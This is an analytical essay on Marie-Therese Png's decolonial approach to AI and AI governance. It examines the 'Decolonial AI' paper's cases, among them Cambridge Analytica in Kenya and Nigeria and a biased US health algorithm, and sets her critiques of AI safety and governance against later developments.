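# Marie-Therese Png on decolonial AI and the Global South in AI governance

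## Who is Marie-Therese Png, and what does she mean by coloniality?

Marie-Therese Png is a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies how the internet affects society. She writes about AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. She draws on decolonial theory, which traces present inequalities to colonial history and seeks to undo them. Throughout her work, she argues that colonial history shapes who benefits from AI and who bears its risks, and that institutions that govern AI without regard to that history will reproduce the old inequalities, even when they mean well.

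Most of the argument is in two papers. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) brought the theory to AI researchers and applied it to five kinds of case, from software that guides police and courts to the low-paid labelling of data. The three are equal authors, so the paper's views belong to all of them. In *At the Tensions of South and North*, which she wrote alone, Png (2022) examined the bodies that make rules for AI and argued that giving poorer countries a seat on them would not be enough.

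Png began her doctorate in October 2018, and the Oxford Internet Institute's page *Marie-Therese Png* still listed her as a student in June 2026. She has also worked as a technology adviser in New York, where she led the design and implementation of the UN Secretary-General's office for digital cooperation, with a special focus on low- and middle-income member states. In her 2022 paper, she named that office among the bodies that had taken up "inclusive" AI governance, and wrote that such initiatives had so far failed to find adequate ways to redress imbalances of power.

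Her link to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is looser than the joint paper might suggest. The 2020 paper lists DeepMind as the affiliation of Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac, but lists only the University of Oxford as hers. Oxford's page calls her a former "Google DeepMind Scholar", which does not by itself mean she was an employee, and an earlier Oxford Internet Institute profile described her as a consultant to the company. In *Marie-Therese Png*, an undated profile from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, she also mentions a project with DeepMind on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Her part concerned geographic representation, or whose values those would be.

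More recently she has studied the minerals and infrastructure behind AI, including during a research post at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. These are also the topics of the thesis she is completing, according to the page *Marie-Therese Png* from Data & Society, a New York institute that studies the social effects of technology. She is an affiliate of Data & Society.

### Colonialism and coloniality

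Mohamed and colleagues describe historical colonialism as colonial powers taking territory, exploiting the land and people's labour, and directly controlling social structures. They quote the historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, "Coloniality is what survives colonialism", and use the term to mean the pattern of power that persists after colonial rule has ended.

South Africa illustrates the difference between colonialism and coloniality. Under colonialism, Dutch and then British officials made many of the colony's African inhabitants carry passes to move about. Britain no longer made South Africa's laws when the apartheid government passed the Population Registration Act in 1950. Yet the Act put every resident into a racial group, which determined much of what that person could do. This is an example of coloniality because the empire's ranking of people continued after its rule had ended.

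Citing Payal Arora, a scholar of digital culture, Png notes that South Africa's Smart ID, a digital identity card, reminds some citizens of the apartheid registers, though this does not show that the card ranks anyone by race today. She uses the example to argue that people's history shapes what they consider a harm to privacy, so a definition written elsewhere may miss some of those harms.

The example also shows that the concept is loose. Mohamed and colleagues use "coloniality" both for present-day activities that resemble colonialism and for the continuity of power between coloniser and colonised. The two senses need different evidence. A company that pays very little for work done in a poor country resembles a colonial employer in some respects, but to show continuity one would have to trace the low wage back to colonial rule, perhaps through labour laws that colonial administrators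 wrote and no later government replaced. Png relies on the second, stronger sense in 2022, when she calls coloniality an explanatory framework for who receives AI's harms and benefits. She adds that historic power dynamics explain only "in part" why South and North see the risks of AI so differently.

### Quijano's four dimensions

The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano introduced the phrase "coloniality of power" in the early 1990s. He argued that Spanish rule in the Americas sorted people by race and then assigned them work by rank, with serfdom for most Indigenous people and slavery for Black people. This ranking continued after independence. In Mohamed and colleagues' summary, this power works through control of four dimensions of social life.

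- **Authority** concerns who makes binding decisions and whose law counts. Png points to legal scholars who argue that lawyers developed many concepts of international law during the colonial era. Any treaty on AI would rest on those concepts.
- **Economy** concerns who works for whom, at what price, and who owns the result. The workers who label training data for AI companies, many of them in former colonies, are the papers' standing example.
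- **Gender and sexuality** come in because colonial authorities imposed European norms of family and sex on the societies they ruled. Among the present-day harms that Mohamed and colleagues list is automated airport screening that systematically flags trans people's bodies for security checks.
- **Knowledge and subjectivity** cover whose learning passes for learning, and how people come to see themselves. Png again cites Arora, who found that companies' idea of privacy draws disproportionately on evidence about Western, white, middle-class people.

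Race is not one of the four because Quijano treated it as the scheme that organised all of them. In 2022, Png listed race separately, along with politics.

The dimensions are broad enough to cover almost any hierarchy, which makes them less useful for explanation. Airport scanners, for example, rely on the assumption that every body is plainly male or female. Europeans lived by that assumption at home before they applied it in their colonies, so classifying the scanner under "gender and sexuality" leaves open whether colonial rule influenced its design.

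### Metropole, periphery and dependence

Historically, a colony's metropole was the country that colonised it. Mohamed and colleagues use the word for any centre of power, and "periphery" for the places or people that are subject to its decisions, have less power and contest its authority. They suggest that technology corporations could count as metropoles today, with civil society and consumers on the periphery.

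This is far from the original meaning. A Google user in San Francisco is peripheral in this sense, though no colonial history lies between the user and the company. One can therefore use the model to find an imbalance of power, but not to say where it came from. Png and her co-authors recognise some of the danger, warning that careless use reduces people's lives to binaries such as "West and the rest" and tempts scholars to speak for the oppressed. They recommend reading more widely, including economic analysis and the work of Edward Said, who set the histories of coloniser and colonised side by side.

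Dependency theory supplies some of that economics. Its founders, many of them Latin American, argued from the late 1940s that poor countries are poor because of the terms on which they take part in the world economy. They rejected the common belief that all countries pass through the same stages of growth and that poor ones are merely further back. The economists Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer argued that raw materials lose value relative to manufactures over the long run, because as people grow richer they spend a smaller share of their income on food and raw materials and a larger share on manufactured goods. If a country exports copper and imports machines, and copper loses a fifth of its value against machines, the country must export a quarter more copper to buy the same machine. Mohamed and colleagues take from the theory the idea that today's dependence follows the historical division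 between metropole and periphery.

Png sees a similar arrangement in digital infrastructure. She cites research by Rosa and Hauge on the points where internet providers connect to the delivery networks of the big American platforms. More than twice as many countries in the Global South as in the North have no such point. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the South has about twice as many countries (Png herself puts the main Southern coalitions at two-thirds of UN membership). But whatever the count, a provider without a nearby connection pays more for access, while the data from which the platforms earn their revenue flow from South to North.

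South Korea and Taiwan don't fit the theory well. Both were Japanese colonies until 1945, and both grew rich by selling manufactures to the countries at the centre. Defenders can reply that these governments protected their new industries rather than simply accepting the terms they were offered. That seems largely right, but it means that later policy, rather than colonial history, explains much of their growth.

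### Three views of decolonisation

Decolonisation can mean ending colonial rule over a territory or undoing colonial patterns in economics, language, culture and thought. Mohamed and colleagues are concerned with the second, structural kind, and they distinguish three views of what it requires.

A case from their introduction helps distinguish these. Large health systems in the United States chose patients for a programme of extra care using software that treated a patient's health spending as a stand-in for need. The systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the software rejected Black patients more often. A clinic in Nairobi might ask an AI researcher for a similar tool.

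On the **decentring view**, people should stop imitating the West in all aspects of life and put their own histories, problems and solutions at the centre. The paper's example is the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who wanted to end the unquestioned place of English in teaching. A researcher who took this view would start by asking the clinic's staff and patients, in their own languages, what they think the problem is, rather than starting from the American tool. The work might then lead to something other than a ranking of patients.

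Supporters of the more accommodating **additive-inclusive view** continue to use existing knowledge, but they explicitly value other approaches and want places where new ones can flourish. They tend to favour pluriversalism, the idea that several ways of knowing can coexist without one universal standard. Under this view, the researcher would keep the statistical method and add local records and local ideas of who needs care. Kenyan researchers would also need the means to develop their own methods, because otherwise only their data would be included.

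Supporters of the **engagement view** call for criticism of science from the margins. They put the needs of marginalised people at the centre of design and ask where knowledge comes from, whom it leaves out and whose interest it serves. A researcher working this way would start by asking who chose the spending variable and who loses by it. Of the three approaches, this is the most likely to have caught the fault in the American software, which was a single unexamined assumption.

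These views are hard to combine, because a researcher cannot both reject Western science as a model and keep it as the base to which other knowledge is added. The authors' first proposal for AI research is closest to engagement, because they want researchers to keep building systems while continually questioning the assumptions and the distribution of power behind them.

### What "Global South" covers

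Png writes that since the end of the Cold War, people have used "Global South" for economically disadvantaged states and "Global North" for those with stable governments and economies. She prefers a wider sense, in which the South is wherever people bear harms that capitalism shifts onto them, usually as part of a colonial legacy. She also widens "North" to mean the hierarchies that European colonisation spread, wherever they now operate. She quotes the Martinican writer Édouard Glissant, for whom the West is "a project, not a place".

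Her first reservation is that the label hides differences between countries. Southern governments differ in political system, level of development, ideology and geopolitical interest, which limits what they can do together. Opinions about AI range from hope that countries can leapfrog stages of development to fear of a new colonialism built on data. She keeps the term partly because it helps build solidarity, a reason more political than analytical.

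She also objects that a map of rich and poor states leaves out subjugated people inside wealthy countries, and elites inside poor ones. She therefore uses "South" in the wider sense as well, which is why New Orleans appears beside Kenya and Nigeria in her list of places where companies tried out predictive software on people with little protection. The wider sense is more accurate, but it can make claims untestable. "The South bears most of AI's burdens" could be checked and found false if "South" means former colonies, but it is true by definition, and so uninformative, if "South" means whoever bears those burdens. Png moves between the two senses, so readers have to work out which one she means each time.

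China fits neither side. Its technology companies, such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, compete with the American giants, and its investment and power over technical standards matter greatly to poorer countries. But Western governments once invaded it, and it has long had a standing in Third World politics. Png reports that some observers see its Digital Silk Road, a programme of technology projects abroad, as neocolonialism and others as a workable alternative to Western domination, and she leaves the long-term outcome open. Her own usage also varies. She names only Western European and North American states as leaders when she defines the dominant discourse on AI, but includes China with them when she discusses who sets standards and who has the standing to define harm.

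## What does the paper "Decolonial AI" argue, and do its cases support it?

Until 2020, decolonial theorists and AI researchers had worked mostly apart. Mohamed and colleagues wanted to bring them together, and their argument has four steps.

1. AI carries values and power. Someone decides what a system should predict and what counts as a good result, and these choices affect who gains from it.
2. Colonial history explains patterns of power that keep recurring. When they recur in how people build, test, use and regulate algorithms, the authors speak of "algorithmic coloniality".
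3. People who know the patterns can anticipate harm. The authors call this "sociotechnical foresight", because it covers a technology together with the society around it.
4. AI researchers should therefore make this kind of criticism part of their daily technical work, rather than add an ethical assessment at the end.

The second step is harder to establish than the first, which few would dispute. "Decolonial AI" sets a low standard for it, counting a case as a "site of coloniality" if it shows structural inequalities that "can be contextualised historically as colonial continuities". This doesn't require showing that colonial history caused the inequalities.

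The paper's cases barely test the third step. Other people had already reported the harms in them, so the cases show that the theory can sort known harms, but not that anyone has used it to foresee a new one. A fair test would record what the theory predicts for a system that is still being designed and compare those predictions with the results of an ordinary impact assessment.

### Three forms of harm at five sites

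Mohamed and colleagues use "algorithmic oppression" to mean that automated systems extend the unjust subordination of one social group and the privileging of another. They locate it in decision systems such as predictive policing in New Delhi, Kenya's Huduma Namba identity scheme, and software that marks Black and queer ways of speaking as toxic. They cite evidence of bias or human rights concerns for these systems, but they don't trace any of them back to colonial rule. Kenya would have been a good case for doing so, since British officials there made African men carry a registration document, the *kipande*.

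Algorithmic exploitation means that companies and institutions take unfair advantage of people, often those who are already marginalised. One example is ghost work, or data labelling, which "Decolonial AI" calls complicated because it also brings economic development and flexible work. Another is beta-testing, or trying early versions of software on real users. The paper objects when organisations test software abroad because the laws there are weaker, but it also includes cases of testing in their own countries. It says that New Zealand's government first aimed its child-welfare predictions at Māori, and that the American data company Palantir tested policing software in New Orleans without public approval.

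The last form, algorithmic dispossession, occurs when regulation concentrates power, assets or rights in a minority at the majority's expense. Its first site is national policy and AI governance. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa were among the countries that refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows, because they did not see their interests in it. Their refusal is good evidence that the declaration served some countries better than others, but weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that developing countries lack the agency to make their own rules, since these three were at the summit and could refuse. Most poor countries are outside the G20 and did not have that chance.

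The fifth site is international development, where companies and agencies offer AI as a remedy for poverty. "Decolonial AI" attributes earlier failures to paternalism and the belief that technology can solve social problems. It recommends that developers design systems with the communities concerned.

### Cambridge Analytica in Kenya and Nigeria

The paper's main example of beta-testing is Cambridge Analytica, the brand used in the US by SCL, a British company that ran election campaigns around the world. It became notorious in March 2018, when its former research director, Christopher Wylie, revealed that it had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Mohamed and colleagues write that the firm tried out algorithmic tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in the US and Britain. They say it chose these countries partly because their data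 protection laws were weaker than Britain's.

"Decolonial AI" calls this a clear example of ethics dumping, the export of harmful or unethical research practices to vulnerable groups or poorer countries. It pairs the term with "ethics shirking", in which an organisation does no more to protect people than the law requires. The charge of ethics dumping holds only if the firm tested something in these countries and went there partly because their laws were weak.

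The dates are a problem for the Kenyan case because Kenya voted in August 2017, after the 2016 British referendum on EU membership and the 2016 US presidential election. Cambridge Analytica closed in May 2018, so it had almost no time to apply in the West anything it had learned from the Kenyan campaign.

But the firm had worked in Kenya before, on Uhuru Kenyatta's 2013 presidential campaign. Global Voices' *Data and Democracy* (2017) draws on the firm's own publicity to describe 47,000 in-person surveys, a profile of the electorate, and a social media campaign to mobilise young people. The strategy drew on voters' need for jobs and their fear of tribal violence. Kenya still had no data protection law in 2017.

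So the order of events is right for 2013, but there is little sign of an algorithm. Wylie joined SCL in June 2013, three months after the vote, and told a House of Commons committee that SCL "did not have any data assets" before he came (DCMS Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018). An executive's boast about the two Kenyatta campaigns, filmed by hidden camera and quoted in Africanews' *Kenya's ruling party says it hired Cambridge Analytica affiliate for branding* (2018), also describes ordinary consultancy. He said the firm had rebranded the party twice and written its manifesto and, he thought, all the speeches. The 2013 campaign may have taught SCL how to poll and persuade, but on this evidence it was not a trial of predictive software.

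Nigeria fits the dates better, but the firm had already begun its data work in America by 2015. According to the ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, SCL commissioned a campaign tool called Ripon in early 2014 for that year's US midterm elections. By the autumn, the firm was receiving data on about 2.1 million American voters, derived from a Facebook personality quiz.

Most of what investigators heard about Nigeria concerned dirty tricks. Wylie told the DCMS Committee (2018) of a plan to use an Israeli intelligence firm to hack the medical records and emails of Muhammadu Buhari, who became president. SCL's head, Alexander Nix, denied working with that firm. The committee also received a violent anti-Muslim video, which a Canadian contractor said it had refused to promote for SCL. In its own publicity, SCL described organising rallies against voting in opposition strongholds on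 polling day. The committee wrote that it had neither the remit nor the capacity to investigate the claims itself. If true, the claims describe serious election interference, but not the testing of an algorithm.

The best support for "Decolonial AI" comes from statements Wylie made elsewhere. Speaking of the Philippines, he told the Philippine news site Rappler that SCL liked to experiment, including with AI, in countries where it was unlikely to get caught, and could then use whatever worked in other countries. He also told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that, as he understood it, there had been an attempt to obtain the browsing histories of people in Trinidad. What he describes is ethics dumping, and he himself called the company an example of modern-day colonialism. But all of this evidence comes from one witness, who wound down his work for the firm in 2014, before the Nigerian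 election.

The firm's tools were less impressive than it advertised. The ICO examined 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents and found mostly standard methods, many of them from free software libraries. It judged that the firm's predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data than for those in it, and some of the firm's own staff were sceptical. It found no involvement by the firm in the British referendum beyond early enquiries about the UK Independence Party's data. It did recover signs of a 2014 plan to target British voters, which the firm did not pursue. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the parliamentary sub-committee that had followed the investigation called the ICO's letter limited in scope.

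On the evidence so far, the cases of Kenya and Nigeria do not support the claim that "Decolonial AI" makes about them. The best-documented misuse of data affected about 30 million voters in the United States, which has no general data protection law. Weak regulation explains the firm's behaviour in both the United States and the Philippines, but colonial history does not. SCL's clients were not all in poor countries either. The DCMS Committee's final report of 2019, *Disinformation and 'fake news'*, lists campaigns in Australia, France, Germany and Italy.

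Mohamed and colleagues make a better point when they ask why the firm's conduct drew international attention only once it affected Western democracies. Bloggers and campaigners were already worried about its role in Kenya in 2017. The final letter from the British regulator's three-year investigation does not mention Kenya or Nigeria.

### The American health algorithm

"Decolonial AI" uses the software that chose American patients for extra care to show how values enter a system. Health systems wanted to cut costs, so they bought a tool that predicted costs. This example comes before the five sites and is not one of them.

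Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published the study behind the example in 2019. They used records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients to compare each patient's risk score with the patient's actual health. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk as candidates for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

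The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, they cut their measure of the bias by 84%.

Recognizing that cost was a bad proxy for need was enough to find the fault and largely repair it, without any knowledge of colonial history. History does help explain why less money was spent on Black patients who were just as ill. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. Some researchers trace part of that distrust to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Knowing this history is useful because it would make a developer suspicious in advance of any system that uses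 past spending to measure need, and probably of one that uses past arrests to measure crime.

It comes from the history of race in the United States, however, and doesn't require a theory of coloniality. The wider theory would be worth adding if it revealed something that US history could not. It might do so if a company took the same software to a country where clinics are still concentrated in the towns that a colonial government built for Europeans, so that low spending in the countryside is a poor measure of need. "Decolonial AI" doesn't examine such a case.

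### Three tactics for AI researchers

Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics but don't claim that these form a complete method. The first is a critical technical practice, an idea they take from Philip Agre's 1997 work, in which the people who build AI also question the assumptions behind it. For example, a researcher working on fairness would ask whom the usual definition protects before trying to satisfy it. The paper cites newer measures of fairness that use causal models to take more account of context.

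This practice can also include using AI to reduce the inequalities that concern the authors, who are not asking anyone to give up the technology. Their example is work by Irene Chen and colleagues, who studied differences in death rates and psychiatric readmissions by race, gender and type of insurance to reduce disparities in care. They also hope for "creole technologies", a historian's term for tools that people adapt to local conditions in ways the inventors did not plan.

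The second tactic is reverse tutelage, in which the centre learns from the periphery. Historians have shown that colonised people changed opinion in the colonising countries through revolt and argument, and "Decolonial AI" argues that AI developers should seek out such lessons. Its simplest example is a program that scores how toxic a comment is. Affected users exposed the program's limitations, and its makers documented improvements in later releases. "Decolonial AI" acknowledges that a critical viewpoint may not have driven solutions like this one, and any company that answers complaints does something similar.

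A harder problem is that reverse tutelage can look much like beta-testing. In both, people with little power find the faults in a system and its owner benefits. The difference is presumably whether those people agreed to take part, gain anything from it and can refuse the result. The paper needs such a rule, because without one a company could describe almost any trial on vulnerable users as learning from them.

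The third tactic is to renew political communities so that the people who live with AI systems can own, contest and reverse them. "Decolonial AI" calls for solidarity instead of benevolence, and for friendship between developers and users. It names existing groups, including Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, which brings African AI researchers together. This tactic is the most ambitious of the three and the least worked out. A group can meet every year without gaining any say over what a company releases, and the paper does not explain how it would gain one.

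### Objections to the decolonial approach

"Decolonial AI" warns against grand histories of injustice as well as crude binaries, but it comes close to such a history when it links nineteenth-century gynaecological experiments on enslaved women to the Tuskegee syphilis study and then to predictive policing in New Orleans. Nothing suggests that Palantir or the police had the earlier cases in mind. A defender can reply that the cases may be connected even if nobody copied the earlier ones, because a society that once tolerated experiments on Black people may tolerate later ones for the same reasons. That is plausible, but it needs evidence, perhaps from comparing how cities with different histories adopted predictive policing.

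Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang's *Decolonization is not a metaphor* (2012) argues that decolonisation means returning land to Indigenous peoples, and that looser uses of the word let others feel absolved while they keep what they took. Mohamed and colleagues can answer that they deal only with structural decolonisation, not with territory. This shows they haven't confused the two, but they also write of "digital territories" that are open to extraction like physical ones, the kind of metaphor Tuck and Yang distrust. The objection doesn't affect the findings about particular harms, but it does count against calling a better fairness measure decolonisation.

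The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argues in *Against Decolonisation* (2022) that scholars apply the label to nearly everything, and that this disregards the agency of Africans, who have chosen and remade much of what critics call colonial. "Decolonial AI" accepts his point about agency in principle. It stresses that colonialism was never only imposition, and its idea of reverse tutelage depends on this. But its cases neglect that agency. It says Cambridge Analytica picked Kenya as a testing ground, and doesn't mention that Kenya's ruling party had hired the firm. I find this the most damaging of the objections, because the party's leaders were clients with aims of their own, and leaving them out hides their responsibility.

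Others doubt that academics in rich countries can do this work. A conference abstract, *The Mule is a Hybrid that Cannot Give Birth* (2026), takes up the Bolivian sociologist Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui's complaint that Northern universities gain prestige from talk of decolonisation while the position of the colonised doesn't change. The abstract is about AI ethics research in general, but the complaint could extend to "Decolonial AI", which came from DeepMind and Oxford. But Mohamed is South African and helped found the Deep Learning Indaba, so at least one author had done some of the institution-building that the paper recommends. It is much harder to show that the paper itself shifted any power or money.

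### Reception and use

Altmetric, a company that tracks online discussion of research, ranked "Decolonial AI" 87th among the 100 most discussed and shared works of 2020. The ranking measures interest rather than agreement. In its summary of the paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute mildly complained that someone still had to make decolonial theory understandable to AI developers. The complaint matters because developers were the paper's intended readers.

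A reading group that discussed "Decolonial AI" in March 2024 liked its use of metropoles and peripheries to describe global power. Members worried that they had recognised only the most obvious colonial patterns and missed others because of their own biases, which is a practical difficulty for any method that relies on developers to spot such patterns. *Pluriversal Alignment* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) applies the paper's three forms of harm to value alignment, and argues against treating alignment as a technical problem of adding up people's preferences.

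## What does Png think AI safety and AI governance leave out?

Png's Future of Life Institute profile is the fullest statement of her views on AI safety, the effort to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. In it, she traces her path to AI back to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. She joined the movement because she cared about reducing poverty. As an undergraduate, she belonged to a student group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that discussed existential risk, the threat of human extinction or permanent collapse.

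The profile probably dates from around 2019, because in it Png calls her DeepMind project recent, and she later wrote that she had interned there on value alignment in the first year of her doctorate. At the time, she called AI safety "incredibly consequential" and praised its researchers for changing their minds when the evidence changed.

Png makes her criticisms as an insider. She felt that discussions of existential risk overlooked genocides and extreme natural disasters in the Global South, which she thought were directly relevant. She wanted researchers to question whether "universal values" are possible, and she thought it might be a problem that "such a small and unrepresentative community" was deciding where civilisation should go. She also wanted to bring together long-term safety and the study of AI's present harms, and asked for clearer definitions of the two fields because people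 often conflate them.

In *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, Png wrote that her work had started in the existential-risk and safety communities but now centred on groups such as Black in AI and the Non Aligned Tech Movement. She added that people who work between such worlds sometimes become complicit in a harmful status quo, a problem she had grappled with herself. She still hoped for more bridges between research areas. In 2022, she listed runaway AI and autonomous weapons among the harms that Northern institutions already discuss, and wrote that Southern scholars expand these concerns. She was calling for more risks to be considered alongside the catastrophic ones.

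### The reply from extinction

People who work on existential risk can answer her complaint about overlooked disasters by arguing that extinction would kill everyone and prevent later generations from being born, so preventing it serves the South as much as the North. Far more people already work on famine and war than on extinction. Effective altruists can add that their movement also gives large sums to prevent malaria, mostly in Africa.

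This answers the charge of neglect well, but not the charge about who decides. Suppose a company believes that a new model has a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and releases it anyway because the expected profits are large. The profits would go to shareholders in California but not to farmers in Kenya, who face the same 1% risk. Nobody has asked the farmers how much risk they would accept, and they could reasonably want a stricter limit.

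Png also worries in the profile that advanced AI could lock in today's global imbalances of power. This worry is closer to the field's own concerns than her point about disasters. Philosophers of existential risk such as Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord count a permanently bad world order as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survives it. Permanent rule by a few countries or companies over the rest could count as one. Png doesn't develop this argument, but it would let her make her case in terms that safety researchers already accept.

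### Whose values, and whose safety?

In 2020, Mohamed and colleagues made some of the same criticisms of the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines from a conference the Future of Life Institute held in California in 2017. They write that the principles focused on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks. They object that the principles did not recognise that risks to peace and security affect conflict zones in developing countries first, or address whose values AI would represent.

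The description is a little unfair, because the principles also include widely shared prosperity and compatibility with cultural diversity. But they leave out who is likely to suffer first and who should decide when values conflict. As for conflict zones, UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used a Turkish-made drone that could attack without a link to an operator. But since 2022, armies have tested much of the new autonomous weaponry in Ukraine, which suggests that this risk arises wherever there is war, not only in the South.

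The paper's more lasting point is about value alignment. Engineers speak of a specification problem when a system does something other than what they want. Mohamed and colleagues ask who "they" are. Suppose a chatbot's designers want it to give sensible advice to people with ageing parents, which they think includes looking at care homes, and the chatbot learns to do exactly that. A user who believes that children must take their parents in will find the advice wrong, even though the chatbot has no fault by the engineers' definition.

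During her internship, Png tried to frame alignment in terms of Buddhist and Confucian ethics, Indigenous philosophies and Ubuntu, a southern African ethic that defines people through their relations with others. But adding traditions doesn't settle what a system should do when they disagree, or who speaks for a tradition when its members disagree. The 2020 paper contains no rule for settling either question.

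Mohamed and colleagues also want discussions of "social safety" alongside technical safety. They don't define the term, but they probably mean cases like the American health software, which worked as its makers intended and still kept sick people out of a care programme. Png goes further in her 2021 statement, with an argument that fits the health software. She argues that what companies call "unintended consequences" are often foreseeable, and that institutions miss them because they know too little about the people affected.

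AI companies and researchers ask more often than they did in 2020 whose values a system should follow. In August 2025, OpenAI published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, and changed some of its written rules in response. The same year, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues reported in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* on a study of 15,000 people in five countries, including Brazil and India. People's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models, even though the models came from different companies. This finding supports Png's suspicion of universal values.

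So the field no longer ignores the question. Her complaint about the small community remains more accurate, because OpenAI wrote the survey and decided which suggestions to adopt, and a thousand people can't represent the world's countries, let alone the disagreements within them.

### Four harms missing from the usual lists

In her 2022 paper, Png turned from safety research to governance. She argued that the dominant lists of AI risks cover bias, privacy, autonomous weapons and runaway systems, but neglect harms from how companies build and own AI.

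One omission is **foreign ownership of infrastructure and data**. Png writes that non-African telecoms companies own most of Africa's undersea cables, fibre networks and data centres, and that servers abroad, for instance in Ireland, hold much of the continent's sensitive data. This makes it harder for local businesses to build on the data and for governments to tax or regulate its use.

Her example of internet interconnection shows how ownership raises costs. If 1,000 customers of a provider in a country without a connection point are watching the same video, each using 5 megabits per second, the provider has to bring in 5,000 megabits per second over international links. If a month's capacity costs $5 per megabit, the provider pays $25,000 a month. If the platform kept a copy inside the country, the video would cross the international link once and the provider would save nearly all of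 that money.

The problem is real, but it predates AI and countries can reduce it. The Internet Society estimated in 2020 that Kenya and Nigeria had raised the share of internet traffic they exchanged locally from about 30% to 70% in eight years, by building exchange points and attracting local copies of popular content. This would help less with AI services. A chatbot generates each answer anew, so stored copies are of little use, and a country that wants the answers generated nearby needs its own costly computing power.

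Png also objects to the control that rich countries and large companies have over **patents and standards**. Patent holders can charge licence fees that stop a poorer country from adapting a technology to local conditions and weaken programmes meant to transfer technology from North to South. Standards have a similar effect if established firms write them around their own products, because newcomers must then redesign their own or pay for a licence. Since 2022, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have weakened the point about patents, though they haven't made advanced chips cheaper.

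In **mineral extraction**, buyers can't see where their materials come from. Traders combine ore from many mines, and processors and component makers handle it before it reaches a chip or battery, so a technology company can plausibly say it doesn't know which mine it is paying. The harm falls on the people who live near the mine. Amnesty International's *What are ‘critical minerals’ and why do they matter for human rights?* (2026) lists forced evictions, dangerous work, violations of Indigenous peoples' rights, and ill health, with polluted air and water among its possible causes.

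The last is **poorly paid data labour**. Companies contract out labelling through platforms and specialised firms, often to countries with low wages and weak labour laws. On some platforms, a client can receive the labels and then refuse to pay, and the worker has little chance of appeal. Png grants that the firms provide jobs, but says they don't adequately protect workers.

The best-known evidence came out after her paper. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that Sama, which she lists under its earlier name of Samasource, had paid Kenyan workers between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, so the workers received between a tenth and a sixth of that. Sama replied that the rate also covered managers, buildings and other costs. In 2025, the labour rights group Equidem published interviews with more than a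 hundred labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, many of whom described serious psychological harm. The interviews show that the harm isn't confined to one contractor, though they can't show how common it is.

AI companies now also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers, many of them in rich countries, to write and grade training material. They earn far more than other data workers, so Png's account fits only the lower-paid part of the market.

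### Do governance bodies still omit them?

The first International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in January 2025, three years after Png's paper. It was the most prominent international review of AI risk, and it covered much of what she had found missing. It had sections on the gap between countries in AI research, on market concentration and on the environment, and it described ghost work and its often precarious conditions.

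The second report, from February 2026, was less helpful to her cause. More than 100 experts wrote it, with advice from a panel that included nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the report's societal risks as effects on jobs and on people's ability to think for themselves. The concern about jobs is that AI might replace them, with demand falling for junior workers in fields such as writing, and not how people who label data are treated. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* mentions the environment among the threats covered, but neither mining nor data work is a headline risk. This suggests that inviting many countries to nominate experts doesn't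 by itself put these subjects on the list.

These omissions are defensible, since a work on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI cannot cover everything. Other bodies have addressed some of what it leaves out. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report* (2026) has a section on the geographically uneven inputs and outcomes of AI, and another that treats the AI divide as a matter of influence as well as access. A separate UN study of AI's carbon, land and water footprints estimated that data centres could use 945 terawatt-hours of energy by 2030, as Grundy (2026) reports in *Hong Kong data centres have some of the world’s worst carbon footprints*.

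Governments have also begun to discuss the minerals AI depends on. In February 2026, the United States held a meeting of 54 countries to secure mineral supplies for chips and other industries. Dialogue Earth's *What does the US pursuit of critical minerals mean* predicted that the meeting would do little for mining sectors in the producer countries. The G7 has been looking for ways to finance alternatives to supply chains linked to China, according to TechRepublic's *G7 Critical Minerals Push Targets AI and Chip Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Png's claim that minerals are left out therefore needs updating, though the governments now discussing them are mainly worried about their own access.

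### The Princeton workshop on minerals

Png mentioned mining as an under-explored harm in 2021, and by 2024 she was studying it with Alondra Nelson and Tatiana Carayannis at the Institute for Advanced Study. In June 2025 they brought together 23 people who worked on AI or mining, two groups that rarely meet. *Workshop on the Geopolitics of Critical Minerals and the AI Supply Chain* (Carayannis, Kane and colleagues, 2025) summarises the discussion. Png is one of its four authors, but the summary does not name speakers or claim a consensus, so the opinions in it are not necessarily hers.

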